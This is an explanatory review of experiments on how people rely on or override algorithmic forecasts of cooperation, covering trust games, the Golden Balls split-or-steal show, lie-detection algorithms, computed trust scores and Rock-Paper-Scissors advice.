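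### Investors who thought the predictor was better

The high guessers, who estimated the hit rate at 75% or more, gave the forecasts more weight than the low guessers did. Explaining the reasons for the forecasts weakened their influence in both groups, by about a quarter among the high guessers and a fifth among the low guessers.

The two groups responded similarly to the bars while they could see them. According to the working paper by Bauer and colleagues, both counted competitiveness against borrowers to about the same extent. The low guessers still gave agreeableness a little weight, while the high guessers gave it none.

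The two groups differed more after the bars were removed. The high guessers kept counting competitiveness against borrowers and gave patience more weight than they had at first, while the low guessers returned roughly to their original way of judging borrowers. The low guessers had apparently used the explanations as a temporary aid, whereas the high guessers treated them as information about people.

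In this experiment, investors who thought highly of the predictor tended to follow more of its forecasts, which on average were better than the investors' own judgement. But they also tended to learn to distrust competitive people, who repaid almost as often as anyone else. The researchers did not assign investors' estimates of the predictor at random, so something else, such as general openness to advice, could have caused both the high estimates and the learning.

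### Might investors have overridden the forecasts on purpose?

So far, an override has counted as a mistake if it reduced the investor's earnings. But she may have had good reasons to give up money, in which case the override was not a mistake.

One possible reason is betrayal aversion. In a 2004 experiment, Iris Bohnet and Richard Zeckhauser found that people demand better odds when another person decides whether they win than when chance does. Being let down by someone seems to hurt more than losing the same amount in a lottery. An investor who feels this way, or who dislikes risk of any sort, could believe a "will repay" forecast and still keep her money. An investor who wants to benefit the borrower might invest even though she expects nothing back.

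Dislike of betrayal and dislike of risk can explain only the overrides of positive forecasts, which made up about 12 of the 23 overrides per 100 decisions in the plain group. Generosity can explain only the other 10 or so.

Generosity cannot explain any of the money that investors lost relative to the predictor. When they invested against a "will not repay" forecast, the borrower would usually have repaid, so generous overrides raised their scores on average. Generosity may also have been a weak motive, because Bauer and colleagues actually paid the borrower in only about one game in twenty. The investor from the first section values each MU of the borrower's at a fifth of one of her own. If the borrower is certain to receive his money, she is willing to invest when the chance of repayment is at least one third. If he receives it only one time in twenty, she needs a 49% chance of repayment,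 almost as high as a selfish investor needs. The instructions said that chance would decide whether the borrower's earnings counted but did not give the odds, so some investors may have overestimated how likely he was to be paid.

Caution could in principle explain the whole shortfall, because investors lost money mainly by keeping it when they should have invested. By the square-root rule used earlier, a moderately cautious person needs a repayment chance of about 71% to invest. If she believes the predictor is right 72% of the time and takes that as the chance that a "will repay" forecast is correct, she has only a slight reason to invest. If she also has some dislike of betrayal, she would keep her money.

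But this investor would keep her money every time, since a negative forecast would give her even less reason to invest. Similarly, somebody generous enough to invest despite a negative forecast would always invest. Only about 6% of the investors always or never invested (the text and the tables in the supplement differ on which was more common). Together they account for only about three of the 23 overrides per 100 decisions. Those who never invested account for one or two points of the 6.7-point shortfall in the plain group.

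The remaining investors invested with some borrowers and not others, and they did not simply follow the forecasts. A fixed preference for safety or generosity explains this only if they also thought they could tell from the traits which borrowers were exceptions. Their judgments based on the traits were nearly worthless, so a cautious investor who relied on such judgments was making a mistake, even if her caution was reasonable.

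Preferences alone also do not account for why explanations made matters worse. The researchers assigned investors to the two groups at random, so cautious and generous people should have been spread about evenly between them. Uneven dropout could have upset this balance somewhat, but the two groups performed almost identically before they saw any forecasts. A general dislike of betrayal would have affected decisions about all borrowers, but the additional overrides were concentrated on the most competitive ones.

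Researchers could measure these motives more directly. To isolate betrayal aversion, they could run a second version in which the investor sees the same forecasts but a computer draws the outcome with the same odds. If she overrides fewer positive forecasts in that version, the difference is due to her reluctance to be let down by a person. Bauer and colleagues did not run such a version, but they did ask every investor how willing she was to take risks and how much of an unexpected $1,000 she would donate. Researchers could use those answers to check whether more cautious investors overrode more positive forecasts and whether more generous investors overrode more negative ones.

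### Forecasts without probabilities

Investors also saw less information than the predictor produced. They read the same sentence about a borrower with a predicted 51% chance of repaying as about one with a 95% chance. The researchers hid the probabilities because people interpret such numbers differently.

Investors could not tell weak positive forecasts from strong ones. If the probabilities are accurate, this makes no difference to a selfish investor who cares only about her average earnings, since she should invest in both cases. But it matters to a cautious investor, because if she needs a 71% chance of cooperation before she invests, she would want to override the weak positive forecasts and follow the strong ones. Some of the seemingly random overrides may have been attempts to guess which forecasts were weak.

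The explanations roughly indicated how strong a forecast was, because one with long red bars among the green ones was probably closer to 50%. An investor who rejected a competitive borrower may therefore have reasoned that the predictor only narrowly favoured repayment, and that this was not good enough for her. That reasoning would have been sound, although nearly all the borrowers rejected this way in this sample would have repaid. Counting the trait twice would lead to the same override, so the two explanations can't be distinguished from the data. Showing the probability to a third group of investors would help. Those worried about weak forecasts would override only the low ones, while those double-counting would still reject competitive borrowers even at 90%.

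To override forecasts well, people also need to know how good their own judgement is. The investors had no results to learn this from. If they had known how little they could tell from the traits, they would have had little reason to override the forecasts.

Three of the same researchers have since studied, with others, whether explanations affect this kind of self-knowledge. In the two experiments in *Knowing (Not) to Know* (Von Zahn, Liebich and colleagues, 2025), specialists repeatedly made predictions in their own field or delegated the task to an AI, and their pay depended on their choices. The experiments tested whether explanations changed the specialists' confidence in their own ability and, through it, their decisions to delegate. Unlike someone who delegates the whole task, an investor in the trust game sees the forecast and keeps the final say. But the trust game lacked a measure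 of self-confidence, because Bauer and colleagues asked investors how often the predictor was right and not how often they thought they were right themselves. Without that second estimate, we cannot tell whether an investor overrode a forecast because she thought little of the predictor or too much of her own judgement.

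## Forecasts of cooperation in a television game show

People make more use of a forecast about a stranger if they see it before watching the stranger. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy (2025), in *Improving Human Deception Detection Using Algorithmic Feedback*, found this with clips from a British game show. Their participants only had to predict whether a contestant would cooperate, so nobody had a reason to override a forecast out of caution or generosity. The researchers also asked participants how good they thought their own predictions were, which Bauer and colleagues had not done in the trust game.

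### Split or steal

*Golden Balls* ran on British television from 2007 to 2009. In the final, two contestants talked for about 20 seconds and then each secretly chose to "split" or "steal" a jackpot, which averaged about £13,400 in the episodes studied. If both split, they shared it. If only one stole, that person took everything, and if both stole, neither got anything. A contestant never earned less by stealing, whatever the other person did, yet 54% of the 430 contestants in the study chose to split.

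The borrower in a trust game responds to the investor's choice, whereas the *Golden Balls* finalists choose at the same time. A contestant who would share with a cooperative partner may therefore steal because she expects the other person to steal, so predicting that she will steal partly means predicting what she thinks of her opponent. The finalists can also make promises, and each has a reason to lie. Both always make a choice, so the researchers knew what every contestant did without having to ask anyone in advance.

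The study's title mentions deception, but its forecasts were about cooperation or defection, not lies, as the lie-detection paper *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2024) points out. Still, the setting was unusual, and so were the contestants. They had reached the final through three rounds of bluffing and voting against each other, none of which the participants saw, and were playing for thousands of pounds on television.

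### What viewers and the predictor could tell from a clip

In the first experiment, 615 people each watched 20 of these conversations and rated from 0 to 100 how likely one contestant was to steal or, in some cases, to split. Participants' answers favored the choice the contestant made 53.5% of the time. Predicting that every contestant would split would have been right 54% of the time for the full set of clips and 57% for the smaller set that many participants saw.

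The hit rate depends on the 50% cut-off, so Serra-Garcia and Gneezy also report the area under the curve (AUC), which measures how well someone ranks the contestants. Here is an invented example with five contestants.

| Contestant | Predicted chance of stealing | Actual choice |
|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | Steal |
| B | 60% | Split |
| C | 45% | Steal |
| D | 30% | Split |
| E | 20% | Split |

The AUC is calculated by pairing each person who stole with each person who split, which gives six pairs. The person who stole has the higher predicted chance of stealing in every pair except C and B, so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. Random guessing scores 0.5 on average. Giving everybody the same number also scores 0.5, because ties count as half. AUC stands for "area under the curve". The curve plots the share of stealers correctly identified against the share of splitters wrongly accused as the cut-off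 moves, and the area under it equals the fraction of pairs ranked correctly.

With a cut-off of 50%, the predictions in the table are right for A, D and E, a hit rate of 60%. If every prediction were 15 points lower, the prediction for B would also be right and the hit rate would rise to 80%. The AUC would still be 0.83 because the ranking would be the same.

The participants' AUC was 0.53, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.52 to 0.54. Given one contestant who stole and one who split, they would have ranked the pair correctly about 53 times in 100. Practice did not seem to help, since the 159 participants who learned each contestant's choice after guessing did no better than the rest. Sound helped a little, as another 240 people who watched the clips muted had an AUC of 0.49, according to the study's working paper, Serra-Garcia and Gneezy (2023).

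The predictor's AUC was 0.71, and its hit rate was 65.6%. Like the one in the trust game, it combined many small decision trees. The researchers trained it on 302 contestants and tested it on the other 128. Its inputs were

- the contestant's age and gender
- facial expressions and direction of gaze, as measured by commercial face-reading software
- the number of words, how positive they were, and any promises to split
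- the pitch and loudness of the voice
- whether anyone mentioned the jackpot, and its size if so
- the technical quality of the recording.

Simpler models did almost as well. An ordinary logistic regression had an AUC of 0.69, and a version with only a few of the inputs had an AUC of 0.70. These figures are imprecise because the test set was small. The confidence interval for the second model ran from 0.60 to 0.79.

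Much of the predictor's advantage came from cues that people could have used. Contestants who made more explicit, unconditional promises to split were less likely to steal. In the working paper, a one-standard-deviation increase in such promises was associated with a chance of stealing about 10 percentage points lower, other things equal, but participants' guesses fell by less than half a percentage point. Older contestants also stole less, and participants mostly missed that too. However, the predictor also gave some weight to picture quality, which is hard to interpret as a sign of anyone's intentions.

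Always predicting "split" would have been right for 57% of the test contestants, and the predictor beat this base rate by almost nine percentage points. The *Golden Balls* participants therefore had good reason to follow the forecasts, unlike the investors in the trust game, whose predictor did worse than its base rate.

### Flags before or after the clip

In the second experiment, 597 new participants all watched the same 20 clips. The researchers flagged a clip only when the predictor gave one of the two choices a chance above 70%. The flag was a sentence giving the algorithm's predicted chance that the contestant would steal as "very high" or "very low".

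Eight of the 20 clips qualified, and each participant saw flags on four of them, two of each kind. The researchers randomly assigned participants to groups that saw flags on different clips, to compare guesses about the same clip with and without its flag. Three of the four flags were right, in line with the predictor's record on such clips. Participants knew that the predictor used facial expressions and speech, but the researchers didn't tell them how accurate it was.

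A control group of 204 people saw no flags. Another 202 saw each flag on a separate screen before the clip. The remaining 191 watched the clip first, with instructions to think about their guess, and saw the flag on the next screen, where they entered their guess. Everyone had to stay on the clip's screen for at least 20 seconds.

Participants received $3.50 and could win a $5 bonus, which depended on one randomly chosen guess. If a participant had guessed the chance that the contestant would steal, the computer drew a number from 1 to 100. When the number was no higher than her guess, she won the bonus only if the contestant had stolen. When it was higher, she entered a lottery for the bonus, and the number drawn was her percentage chance of winning.

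Under this rule, she does best by stating what she believes. Suppose she believes the chance of stealing is 60%. If she says 80% and the computer draws 70, she has to bet on the contestant at 60% when she could have had a 70% lottery. If she says 40% and the computer draws 50, she gets a 50% lottery and misses the 60% bet. There is only one prize to win, so disliking risk gives her no reason to change her answer. But a guess 20 points away from her real belief would have cost her only about half a cent on average.

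### How far predictions moved, and whether they improved

The table gives the results for the clips that carried flags. For the control group, it shows guesses about the same clips without them.

| | No flags | Flag before clip | Flag after clip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean predicted chance of stealing, "very low" clips | 37.4% | 26.7% | 36.3% |
| Mean predicted chance of stealing, "very high" clips | 43.7% | 64.7% | 52.5% |
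| Correct predictions, "very low" clips | 62.7% | 66.6% | 62.6% |
| Correct predictions, "very high" clips | 40.7% | 60.9% | 46.9% |
| Correct predictions, both kinds | 51.7% | 63.8% | 54.8% |
| Score from following every flag | 75% | 75% | 75% |

Without flags, participants thought contestants in the "very high" clips were only 6 points more likely to steal than those in the "very low" clips. The difference grew to 38 points when participants saw the flags before the clips and to 16 when they saw them afterwards. A "very low" flag shown after the clip lowered guesses by only about one point in the raw averages, and by four once the researchers adjusted for differences between clips.

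Accuracy on these clips rose by 12 points with early flags and by 3 with late ones. The AUC rose from 0.54 to 0.66 with early flags and to 0.58 with late ones, and only the increase with early flags was statistically significant. Part of the gain from early flags was probably luck, because the group that saw them was also about three points more accurate on clips without flags and had this lead before anybody saw the first flag. After adjusting for this lead, Serra-Garcia and Gneezy estimate that early flags raised accuracy by 6 points on "very low" clips and by 14 on "very high" ones.

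Participants would still have done better by following every flag, which would have given them a score of 75%. Those who saw the flags first scored 11 percentage points lower than that, and those who saw them afterwards scored 20 points lower.

The researchers do not report how often people overrode the flags, but we can estimate it. If participants overrode right and wrong flags equally often, each percentage point of overrides lowered their accuracy by half a point. On that assumption, the early group overrode about 22% of flags, close to the 23% for plain forecasts in the trust game, and the late group overrode about 40%. The control group, who never saw the flags, disagreed with about 47% of them. So early flags changed people's minds in roughly half of the cases where they would otherwise have disagreed, and late flags did so in about one in eight.

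A separate experiment in the working paper supports the estimate for early flags. In it, 256 people saw flags at the same time as the clips. Every flag was correct, so their 75% accuracy on those clips is also the rate at which they followed the flags. The researchers let another 245 people choose, before starting, to hand over their predictions for the flagged clips to the algorithm, and slightly more than half did. Including both those who accepted and those who declined, this group's predictions agreed with about 86% of flags. Apparently, some people who would have overridden individual forecasts were willing to let the algorithm decide for them.

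### What participants thought of the flags' accuracy

After the 20 clips, participants who had seen flags imagined ten clips with a "very high" flag and estimated how many of those flags would be right. They did the same for "very low" flags and earned $1 for each estimate that was exactly right.

| | Flag before clip | Flag after clip | True hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate for "very low" flags | 61.9% | 62.3% | 79.3% |
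| Estimate for "very high" flags | 59.5% | 57.1% | 64.3% |

The true hit rates come from all the extreme forecasts the predictor made for contestants outside its training data. The estimates were too low in every case, by about 17 points for "very low" forecasts and 5 to 7 points for "very high" ones.

The *Golden Balls* participants, who had no figure to start from, guessed about 60%, while the trust-game investors, who had read their predictor's recall, guessed in the low seventies on average. Anchoring on the recall would explain the investors' higher guesses, but the comparison is only suggestive because the two experiments also differed in their tasks, their predictors and how the question was asked.

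Participants gave the two kinds of flag similar ratings, although "very low" flags were right much more often. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy suggest that splitters may reveal more than stealers do. The base rate could also explain the difference in accuracy. In the test set, 57% of contestants split and 43% stole, so a "very low" flag was right 22 points more often than predicting that everyone would split, and a "very high" flag was right 21 points more often than predicting that everyone would steal. By this measure, the two kinds were about equally informative.

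The two groups rated the flags' accuracy almost the same but used the flags differently. If the clip tells a viewer little, her guess should depend on how far she trusts the flag. Based on the average estimates of the flags' accuracy, she would put the chance of stealing at about 38% after a "very low" flag and just under 60% after a "very high" one. The late group's guesses were fairly close to this, at 36% and 53%. The early group, which saw the flags first, made more extreme guesses of 27% and 65%, closer to the 21% and 64% that the true hit rates imply. The early group acted as if the flags were more accurate than they later said they were, and predicted better as a result.

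Participants also estimated how many of their own 20 predictions were right. Those who saw the flags early estimated 57.7% and scored 59.2%, while those who saw them late estimated 60.6% and scored 55.4%. The late group therefore thought their own predictions were more accurate than the "very high" flags and nearly as accurate as the "very low" ones. An investor with such beliefs would have seen little reason to follow a forecast she disagreed with. But participants gave these estimates at the end, and having relied on their own judgement may have made them more confident in it.

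### Why the order might matter

Both groups had the same information by the time they guessed, so a perfectly rational viewer would have given the same answer in either order. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy favour confirmation bias as the explanation. A viewer who has just read that a contestant will probably steal may look for signs of it and take a nervous smile as one, whereas a viewer who watches first forms her own impression and then judges the flag by it.

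Anchoring would produce the same pattern without changing what participants see in the clip. The flag would pull their guess towards a high or low number, and watching the clip would not fully correct it. The experiment cannot separate these two explanations because the researchers recorded only the final guess. They could try flags that participants know to be random. Such a flag might still act as an anchor, but participants would have no reason to look for evidence that it was right.

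A more recent experiment, *First Impressions* (2026), found a similar effect of order outside cooperation. AI summaries had more effect on people's attitudes and intentions to buy when they came before user reviews than when they came after. The reviews had about the same influence in either position. If people generally favoured whatever they saw first, the reviews should also have had more influence when they came first, so something about the AI summaries seems to have made them lose influence more easily when they came second.

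The viewing times give little support to another possible explanation, that people follow an early flag to avoid watching closely. Participants spent on average 36.5 seconds on a clip when the flag came first and 38.2 seconds when it came afterwards. The difference could easily be chance, and both times are well above the required 20 seconds. However, time on the screen is an imperfect measure of attention, and the early group may have spent some of it on the slider, because they entered their guesses on the same screen as the clip.

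The late group may instead have felt committed to a first judgement. They had not written one down, but the instructions had told them to think about their guess before they saw the flag. That instruction may itself have suggested that their own view should count for more. The early group had no such instruction, so the groups differed in more than timing. The researchers tried both layouts in the control group and found that splitting the clip and the guess across two screens made no difference on its own.

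Two 2026 studies suggest that people still rely on an algorithm's advice even after writing down their own first judgement. Researchers often express this reliance as a weight, where 0 means keeping one's first answer and 1 means adopting the advice completely. In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), people made a forecast, saw an AI's recommendation and then gave a final forecast. They gave the recommendation a weight of 0.55 or 0.65, depending on which of two AI systems it came from. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts gave an AI's estimates a weight of about 0.5 after making their own.

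A comparable weight for *Golden Balls* can only be approximate, because participants never saw the predictor's percentages. In the working paper's separate experiment, the predicted chance of stealing averaged 14% for contestants flagged "very low" and 79% for those flagged "very high". If the flags here stood for similar numbers, the early group gave them a weight of about 0.54 and the late group about 0.17. The late group's figure is far below those in the other two studies, where people had recorded a first answer, so commitment to a first judgement can't be the whole explanation. People may find a specific number easier to combine with their own than a phrase like "very high chance", or they may trust themselves more when judging a face than when making a numerical estimate.

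When the researchers asked participants how they had used the flags, 71% of the early group described relying on the algorithm at least partly, compared with 35% of the late group. These answers fit the main result but do not show what caused it, because we would expect them whether the cause was confirmation bias, anchoring or the instruction to think first.

Serra-Garcia and Gneezy also sorted 13 earlier studies by timing. Advice affected decisions in all nine studies where it came first, and they counted no effect in the four where it came after people had formed a view. But the studies involved people as varied as insurance shoppers, restaurant inspectors and judges, so they differed in much more than timing. The experiment with flags is much better evidence. It shows that asking people to form their own impression first can greatly weaken a forecast's influence, at least when the forecast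 is a short verbal label of unknown accuracy. Confirmation bias is a plausible explanation, but the experiment does not establish it.

### A lie-detection algorithm

*Lie detection algorithms disrupt the social dynamics of accusation behavior* (von Schenk, Klockmann and colleagues, 2024) reports a related experiment on false statements rather than cooperation. Each of 2,040 participants read a stranger's description of a weekend plan and judged whether it was true, knowing that half of the descriptions were false. Unaided, they were right 46% of the time and called only 19% of the statements false. The algorithm was right 67% of the time. When everyone received its prediction, participants' accuracy rose to 56%, still well below the algorithm's. They accepted 87% of its "true" predictions but only 40% of its "false" ones. An accusation could cost the writer a bonus, so some participants may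 have been reluctant to accuse, whatever they thought of the algorithm. When predictions cost £0.05, about a third of people asked for one, and those who received it followed it 88% of the time. People were more likely to ask if they thought the algorithm was better than they were, but their estimates of its accuracy alone did not predict who asked. As in *Golden Balls*, people's opinion of their own judgement seems to matter as well as their opinion of the algorithm, but we cannot tell from these results how often people would override a forecast that someone will cooperate.

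## Computed trust scores and move-by-move advice in repeated games

Investors in Bauer and colleagues' trust game made all their decisions before learning whether any forecast was right. In two other experiments, people played many rounds and saw the results as they went, so they could compare an algorithm's output with what other players did. In one, a repeated trust game, investors sent more money to partners with higher computed trust scores. In the other, Rock-Paper-Scissors, players relied more on an algorithm's advice if it had done well early on, but they still overrode half of the advice that contradicted their own choice.

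### A score computed from a partner's past behaviour

Ignat, Dang and Shalin (2019), in *The influence of trust score on cooperative behavior*, used a trust game in which the investor can send the borrower any whole number of units from 0 to 10. The researchers triple that sum, and the borrower returns as much of the tripled sum as he likes. The researchers don't multiply what he returns, so the investor gains only if he returns more than a third of what he received.

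Players meet the same partners several times and switch between the two roles. In some games, each player sees a score between 0 and 1 for her current partner. The score depends only on how that partner has treated her in earlier rounds, so two players can see different scores for the same person. Every partner starts at 0.5.

The calculation begins with the share of the available money that the partner handed over, *s*. For an investor, this is the amount sent divided by 10, and for a borrower it is the amount returned divided by the tripled sum. The score for a single round is

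round score = ln(1 + (*e* − 1) × *s*),

which is 0 for someone who hands over nothing, 0.62 for someone who hands over half and 1 for someone who hands over everything. The formula then updates a running score:

running score = *α* × round score + (1 − *α*) × previous running score.

The weight *α* is 0.25 if the partner does the same as last time, but about 0.72 if he goes from handing over everything to handing over nothing, so a sudden change counts for much more than another round of the same behaviour. The formula also lowers the score of a partner whose behaviour has fluctuated, and lowers it more for drops than for rises.

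*Trust assessment in large-scale collaborative systems* (Dang, 2018), a doctoral thesis on the same experiment, gives the constants. With these constants, a partner who hands over everything three times, then nothing, then everything again gets the following scores.

| Meeting | Share handed over | Score afterwards | Simple average so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0.72 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 100% | 0.78 | 1.00 |
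| 3 | 100% | 0.82 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 0% | 0.21 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 100% | 0.67 | 0.80 |

The trust score in *Computational Trust Model for Repeated Trust Games* (Dang and Ignat, 2016) is a hand-written formula that uses only a player's past behaviour. Bauer and colleagues' predictor, by contrast, learned from examples which traits go with repayment. Dang chose the formula's constants by trial and error on simulated players, looking for values that clearly separated stingy, moderate and generous players and gave low scores to those who started generously and then stopped.

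Such a score is no help with a stranger, and an attentive player with a perfect memory would already know everything that goes into it. A player can also raise her score by being more generous, whereas Bauer and colleagues' borrowers had made their choices before anyone saw a forecast about them. Most importantly, a score of 0.82 does not mean that the partner has an 82% chance of repaying. Because the score is not a yes-or-no forecast, it has no hit rate, and researchers can only measure how closely it tracks what the partner does next.

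### Effects on the sums sent and returned

Ignat and colleagues recruited 30 people in five groups of six. Each group played four games of 25 rounds, in random order, over about two hours. In one game, players knew nothing about their current partner. In the other three, they saw the partner's nickname (such as "Mr. Black"), the partner's trust score, or both. The nicknames changed between games, so nobody could carry a reputation from one game to the next. Players knew that the score was based on the partner's earlier behaviour, but not how it was calculated.

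| | No information | Nickname | Score | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average share sent by investors | 30.0% | 53.0% | 52.9% | 54.5% |
| Average share returned by borrowers | 26.2% | 44.1% | 47.6% | 47.7% |
| Investors who sent nothing | 33.3% | 9.3% | 13.6% | 12.7% |
| Borrowers who received money and returned nothing | 36.8% | 8.5% | 8.3% | 4.5% |

When investors had no information, they lost by trusting, getting back about 0.8 units for each unit they sent. When the score was on screen, they got back about 1.4. Investors without information also sent less as the game went on, which did not happen in the other three conditions.

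The score raised the amount sent by 23 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of 13 to 35 points. A nickname raised it about as much, and showing both raised it no more than showing either alone. However, the experiment was too small to rule out moderate differences among these three games. Players in a group also influence each other, so in a sense there were only five independent observations. The benefit of having information about partners largely held up in a stricter analysis that allows for this.

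Every player received a 10-euro coupon, and the highest earner in each group received a second one. Players were therefore competing for a prize, which may have affected how they treated each other.

The experiment can't show whether the score increased cooperation by helping investors choose whom to trust or by giving everyone a reason to keep a good record. It also didn't include a game with meaningless scores, so random numbers might have worked as well. Dang raises this possibility and replies that the score does predict behaviour, but players might have responded to a number on the screen even if it didn't.

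### How well the score predicted behaviour, and who used it

According to Dang, the score accounted for 55% of the variation in the share that players handed over next, across both roles. The average of a player's past behaviour accounted for 42%, and the player's most recent choice for 43%. In data from two other research teams' trust games, the score accounted for 40% and 36%, still more than either simpler method but by a smaller margin.

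The score was worse at predicting what the borrower would return, which is what an investor mainly needs to know. Ignat and colleagues analysed the fourth and fifth meetings of each pair separately, using the borrower's score, the investor's score and the amount received to predict the share that the borrower returned. These three numbers accounted for 18% to 45% of the variation in that share when players could not see the scores, and 8% to 13% when they could.

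So the score was least informative about borrowers in the games where investors could use it, possibly because borrowers behaved more alike once they knew investors could see a score. Far fewer returned nothing, which left less variation to predict. But nicknames affected cooperation similarly without reducing predictability as much, so this is probably not the whole explanation.

Investors responded to the score. The average score of an investor's partners accounted for more than 60% of the differences in how much investors sent in the two games that displayed it, but almost none in the two games that hid it. Investors who saw scores but no nicknames had no other way to tell their partners apart, so the difference is good evidence that they used the scores. Those who saw only nicknames also sent more to partners with better records by the fourth and fifth meetings, which suggests that they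 remembered some of their partners' past behavior.

In most of the analyses, the amount a borrower returned was unrelated to the investor's score, and in the few exceptions the relationship was positive in some and negative in others. This makes sense, because a borrower already has the money when he decides how much to return. He might want to reward a generous investor or protect his own record, but he doesn't need a forecast of what the investor will do in that round.

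These results show that investors acted on the scores, but not that they had learned how accurate the scores were. Testing that would require checking whether investors gave the scores more weight after high-scoring partners had repaid them and low-scoring partners had not, and the researchers don't report this comparison.

### Advice in Rock-Paper-Scissors

The second experiment comes closer to this test. In *Dynamics of Reliance on Algorithmic Advice* (Gill, Gillenkirch and colleagues, 2024), 176 people played Rock-Paper-Scissors at a university laboratory in Mainz. Nobody can cooperate in this game, since one player's win is the other's loss. The experiment is therefore about predicting an opponent who wants to be unpredictable, whereas a borrower who intends to repay usually wants the investor to know it.

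No algorithm can beat a player who chooses at random, but people tend to follow patterns. Many open with rock, for example, or repeat a winning move and change a losing one. The researchers took a strong program from an online contest and trained it on about 10,000 rounds against people. It searches the opponent's moves, up to 25 rounds back, for sequences it has encountered before, and recommends the move most likely to win.

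Everyone first played 50 rounds against another person and 50 against the algorithm. Then 88 of them played 50 rounds with the algorithm's advice against the other 88, who had none. In another 50 rounds, everyone had advice and played against a copy of the same algorithm. Half the sessions ran these last two stages in the opposite order.

In each round with advice, a player chose a move, saw the recommendation, and then either kept her move or switched. She then saw the opponent's move, so she knew what both her own choice and the recommended one would have earned. An investor who keeps her money doesn't learn what the borrower would have done with it.

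The researchers paid 2 euros for a win and 1 euro for a draw in 12 randomly selected rounds, three from each stage. Against a human opponent, a player who always followed the advice would have won 35.2% of rounds and lost 30.6%, compared with 30.8% and 35.3% without it. Following the advice would therefore have earned a player only about nine cents more per paid round, so players had little to lose by ignoring it.

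### How often players followed the advice

Because players recorded a first choice, this experiment measures reliance directly, whereas we could only estimate it for the trust game and *Golden Balls*. Against human opponents, players overrode 50.2% of the recommendations that differed from their first choice, so their reliance level, as Guo and colleagues define it, was about 50%. This is close to our rough estimates for investors with plain forecasts and for viewers who saw flags before the clip.

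The advised players averaged 50.13 points in 50 rounds, where 50 is a tie, and lost slightly more matches than they won. They would have done better on average by following all the advice. The half who overrode the advice less often did better than their opponents, and the other half did worse than theirs. The gap between the two halves grew as the game went on, so players were not converging on a sensible level of reliance.

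What happened in one round affected whether players overrode the advice in the next. The table shows how often they did so.

| | After a win | After a draw | After a loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had followed the advice | 21% | 28% | 33% |
| Had overridden the advice | 55% | 56% | 39% |

The rows differ partly because some people override advice habitually, but Gill and colleagues found a similar pattern when they compared each player with herself in other rounds. Players treated a draw as worse than a win after following the advice, but when they had overridden it, they were just as likely to override again after either result. The researchers conclude that people judge the algorithm more strictly than themselves.

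After a loss, players also took some account of what the other option would have brought, but after a win they seemed to ignore it. Players who had followed the advice and lost were more likely to override it next time if their own first choice would have won. Those who had overridden it and lost became more willing to follow it mainly if the advice would have won.

People who were more familiar with algorithms overrode the algorithm less often, and so did people who thought they were good at strategy games. The researchers asked about both after the game, so the answers may partly reflect how the game went.

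Players overrode 61% of contradicting recommendations when they faced the copy of the algorithm. They may have reasoned that the advice gave them no advantage over an opponent of equal strength. The links with familiarity and self-rated skill disappeared, so findings about one kind of opponent may not apply to another, even within the same game.

### Reliance and the observed record

Players who had seen the advice win more often in the early rounds overrode it less later. The correlation was −0.29 for the first five rounds and −0.26 for the first 25. Early losses showed the opposite pattern, and the correlation rose from 0.14 after five rounds to 0.30 after 25. The success of players' own first choices made no clear difference. Reliance was therefore only modestly related to the algorithm's record, since a correlation of 0.3 accounts for about 9% of the variation between players.

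A short record was a poor guide to how good the advice was. If a recommendation wins 35.2% of the time and loses 30.6%, it will lose more often than it wins in about 35% of ten-round stretches, just by chance. A player who gave up on the advice after such a start was responding to the record but still making a mistake. The early rounds contained some information, because some opponents are easier to predict than others, but most of the variation in early results was probably luck.

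Players also had a longer record to draw on, the 50 rounds they had played against the algorithm. Their scores in those rounds did not noticeably affect whether they took its advice when playing a human. But when they played the copy, those who had scored better against the algorithm overrode its advice more often.

The researchers didn't ask players in either experiment how often they thought the scores or recommendations were right. A recommended move in Rock-Paper-Scissors wins only if the opponent makes the move it is meant to beat, so we can infer that the forecasts behind the recommendations were right about 35% of the time, compared with 33% for random guesses. We can't infer players' own estimates from how often they followed the advice, because even someone who thought it barely better than her own choices had reason to follow it every time.

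## What the predicted people believe about the predictor

Some people change their behaviour to match a model's prediction of it once they learn what the prediction is. Bauer and Gill (2023), in *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall*, found this in a trust game in which all 566 participants were borrowers. On average, the borrowers' guesses of the predictor's hit rate almost exactly matched its hit rate on test data. But the hit rate rose when some borrowers changed their behaviour to match the predictions, so a guess that was right beforehand would then have been too low.

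### Five conditions and two forecasts

As in the earlier trust game, the investor keeps or invests all 10 MU, but here the researchers triple the investment and the borrower can return anything from 0 to 30 MU. The investor gains only if he returns more than 10 MU, and the predictor forecasts whether he will.

The borrowers first answered questions about 15 personal traits, without knowing that the researchers would use 12 of these traits to make a forecast. The study had five conditions.

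| Condition | Source of the forecast | Had the investor seen it? |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | No forecast | – |
| Algorithm, public | Machine-learning model | Yes |
| Algorithm, private | Machine-learning model | No |
| Experts, public | Human experts | Yes |
| Experts, private | Human experts | No |

Borrowers in the four forecast conditions each stated how much they would repay if the forecast was "more than 10 MU" and how much if it was "10 MU or less". They learned their real forecast only afterwards, and it determined which of the two decisions counted. The experiment's registration, *Mirror mirror in the wall* (Bauer and Gill, 2022), explains that this design shows how the same person responds to either forecast while still using a real model. The drawback is that someone who answers both questions together may feel that the answers should differ.

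The comparison with the baseline has another small weakness. *Mirror Mirror on the Wall (Additional data collection)* (Bauer, 2022) describes a plan to recruit about 200 more people two months after the first round, all for the forecast conditions, so the baseline group came only from the first round.

The model was a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees. Bauer and Gill had data on 1,048 people from a study at a German university. They trained the model on 85% of the data and tested it on the rest. On the test data, its accuracy was 63% and its recall was 75%. Its precision, the share of its "will repay" forecasts that were correct, was 70%.

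We can work out the base rate from these three figures. Let *b* be the share of people in the test data who repaid. The model missed a quarter of them (0.25*b*) and correctly labelled the rest (0.75*b*). Those correct labels made up 70% of its "will repay" forecasts, so the wrong "will repay" forecasts came to 0.75*b* × 0.3/0.7, or about 0.32*b*. The errors therefore totalled about 0.57*b*, which was 37% of all forecasts, so *b* is about 65%. Predicting that everybody would repay would have been right about 65% of the time, at least as often as the model.

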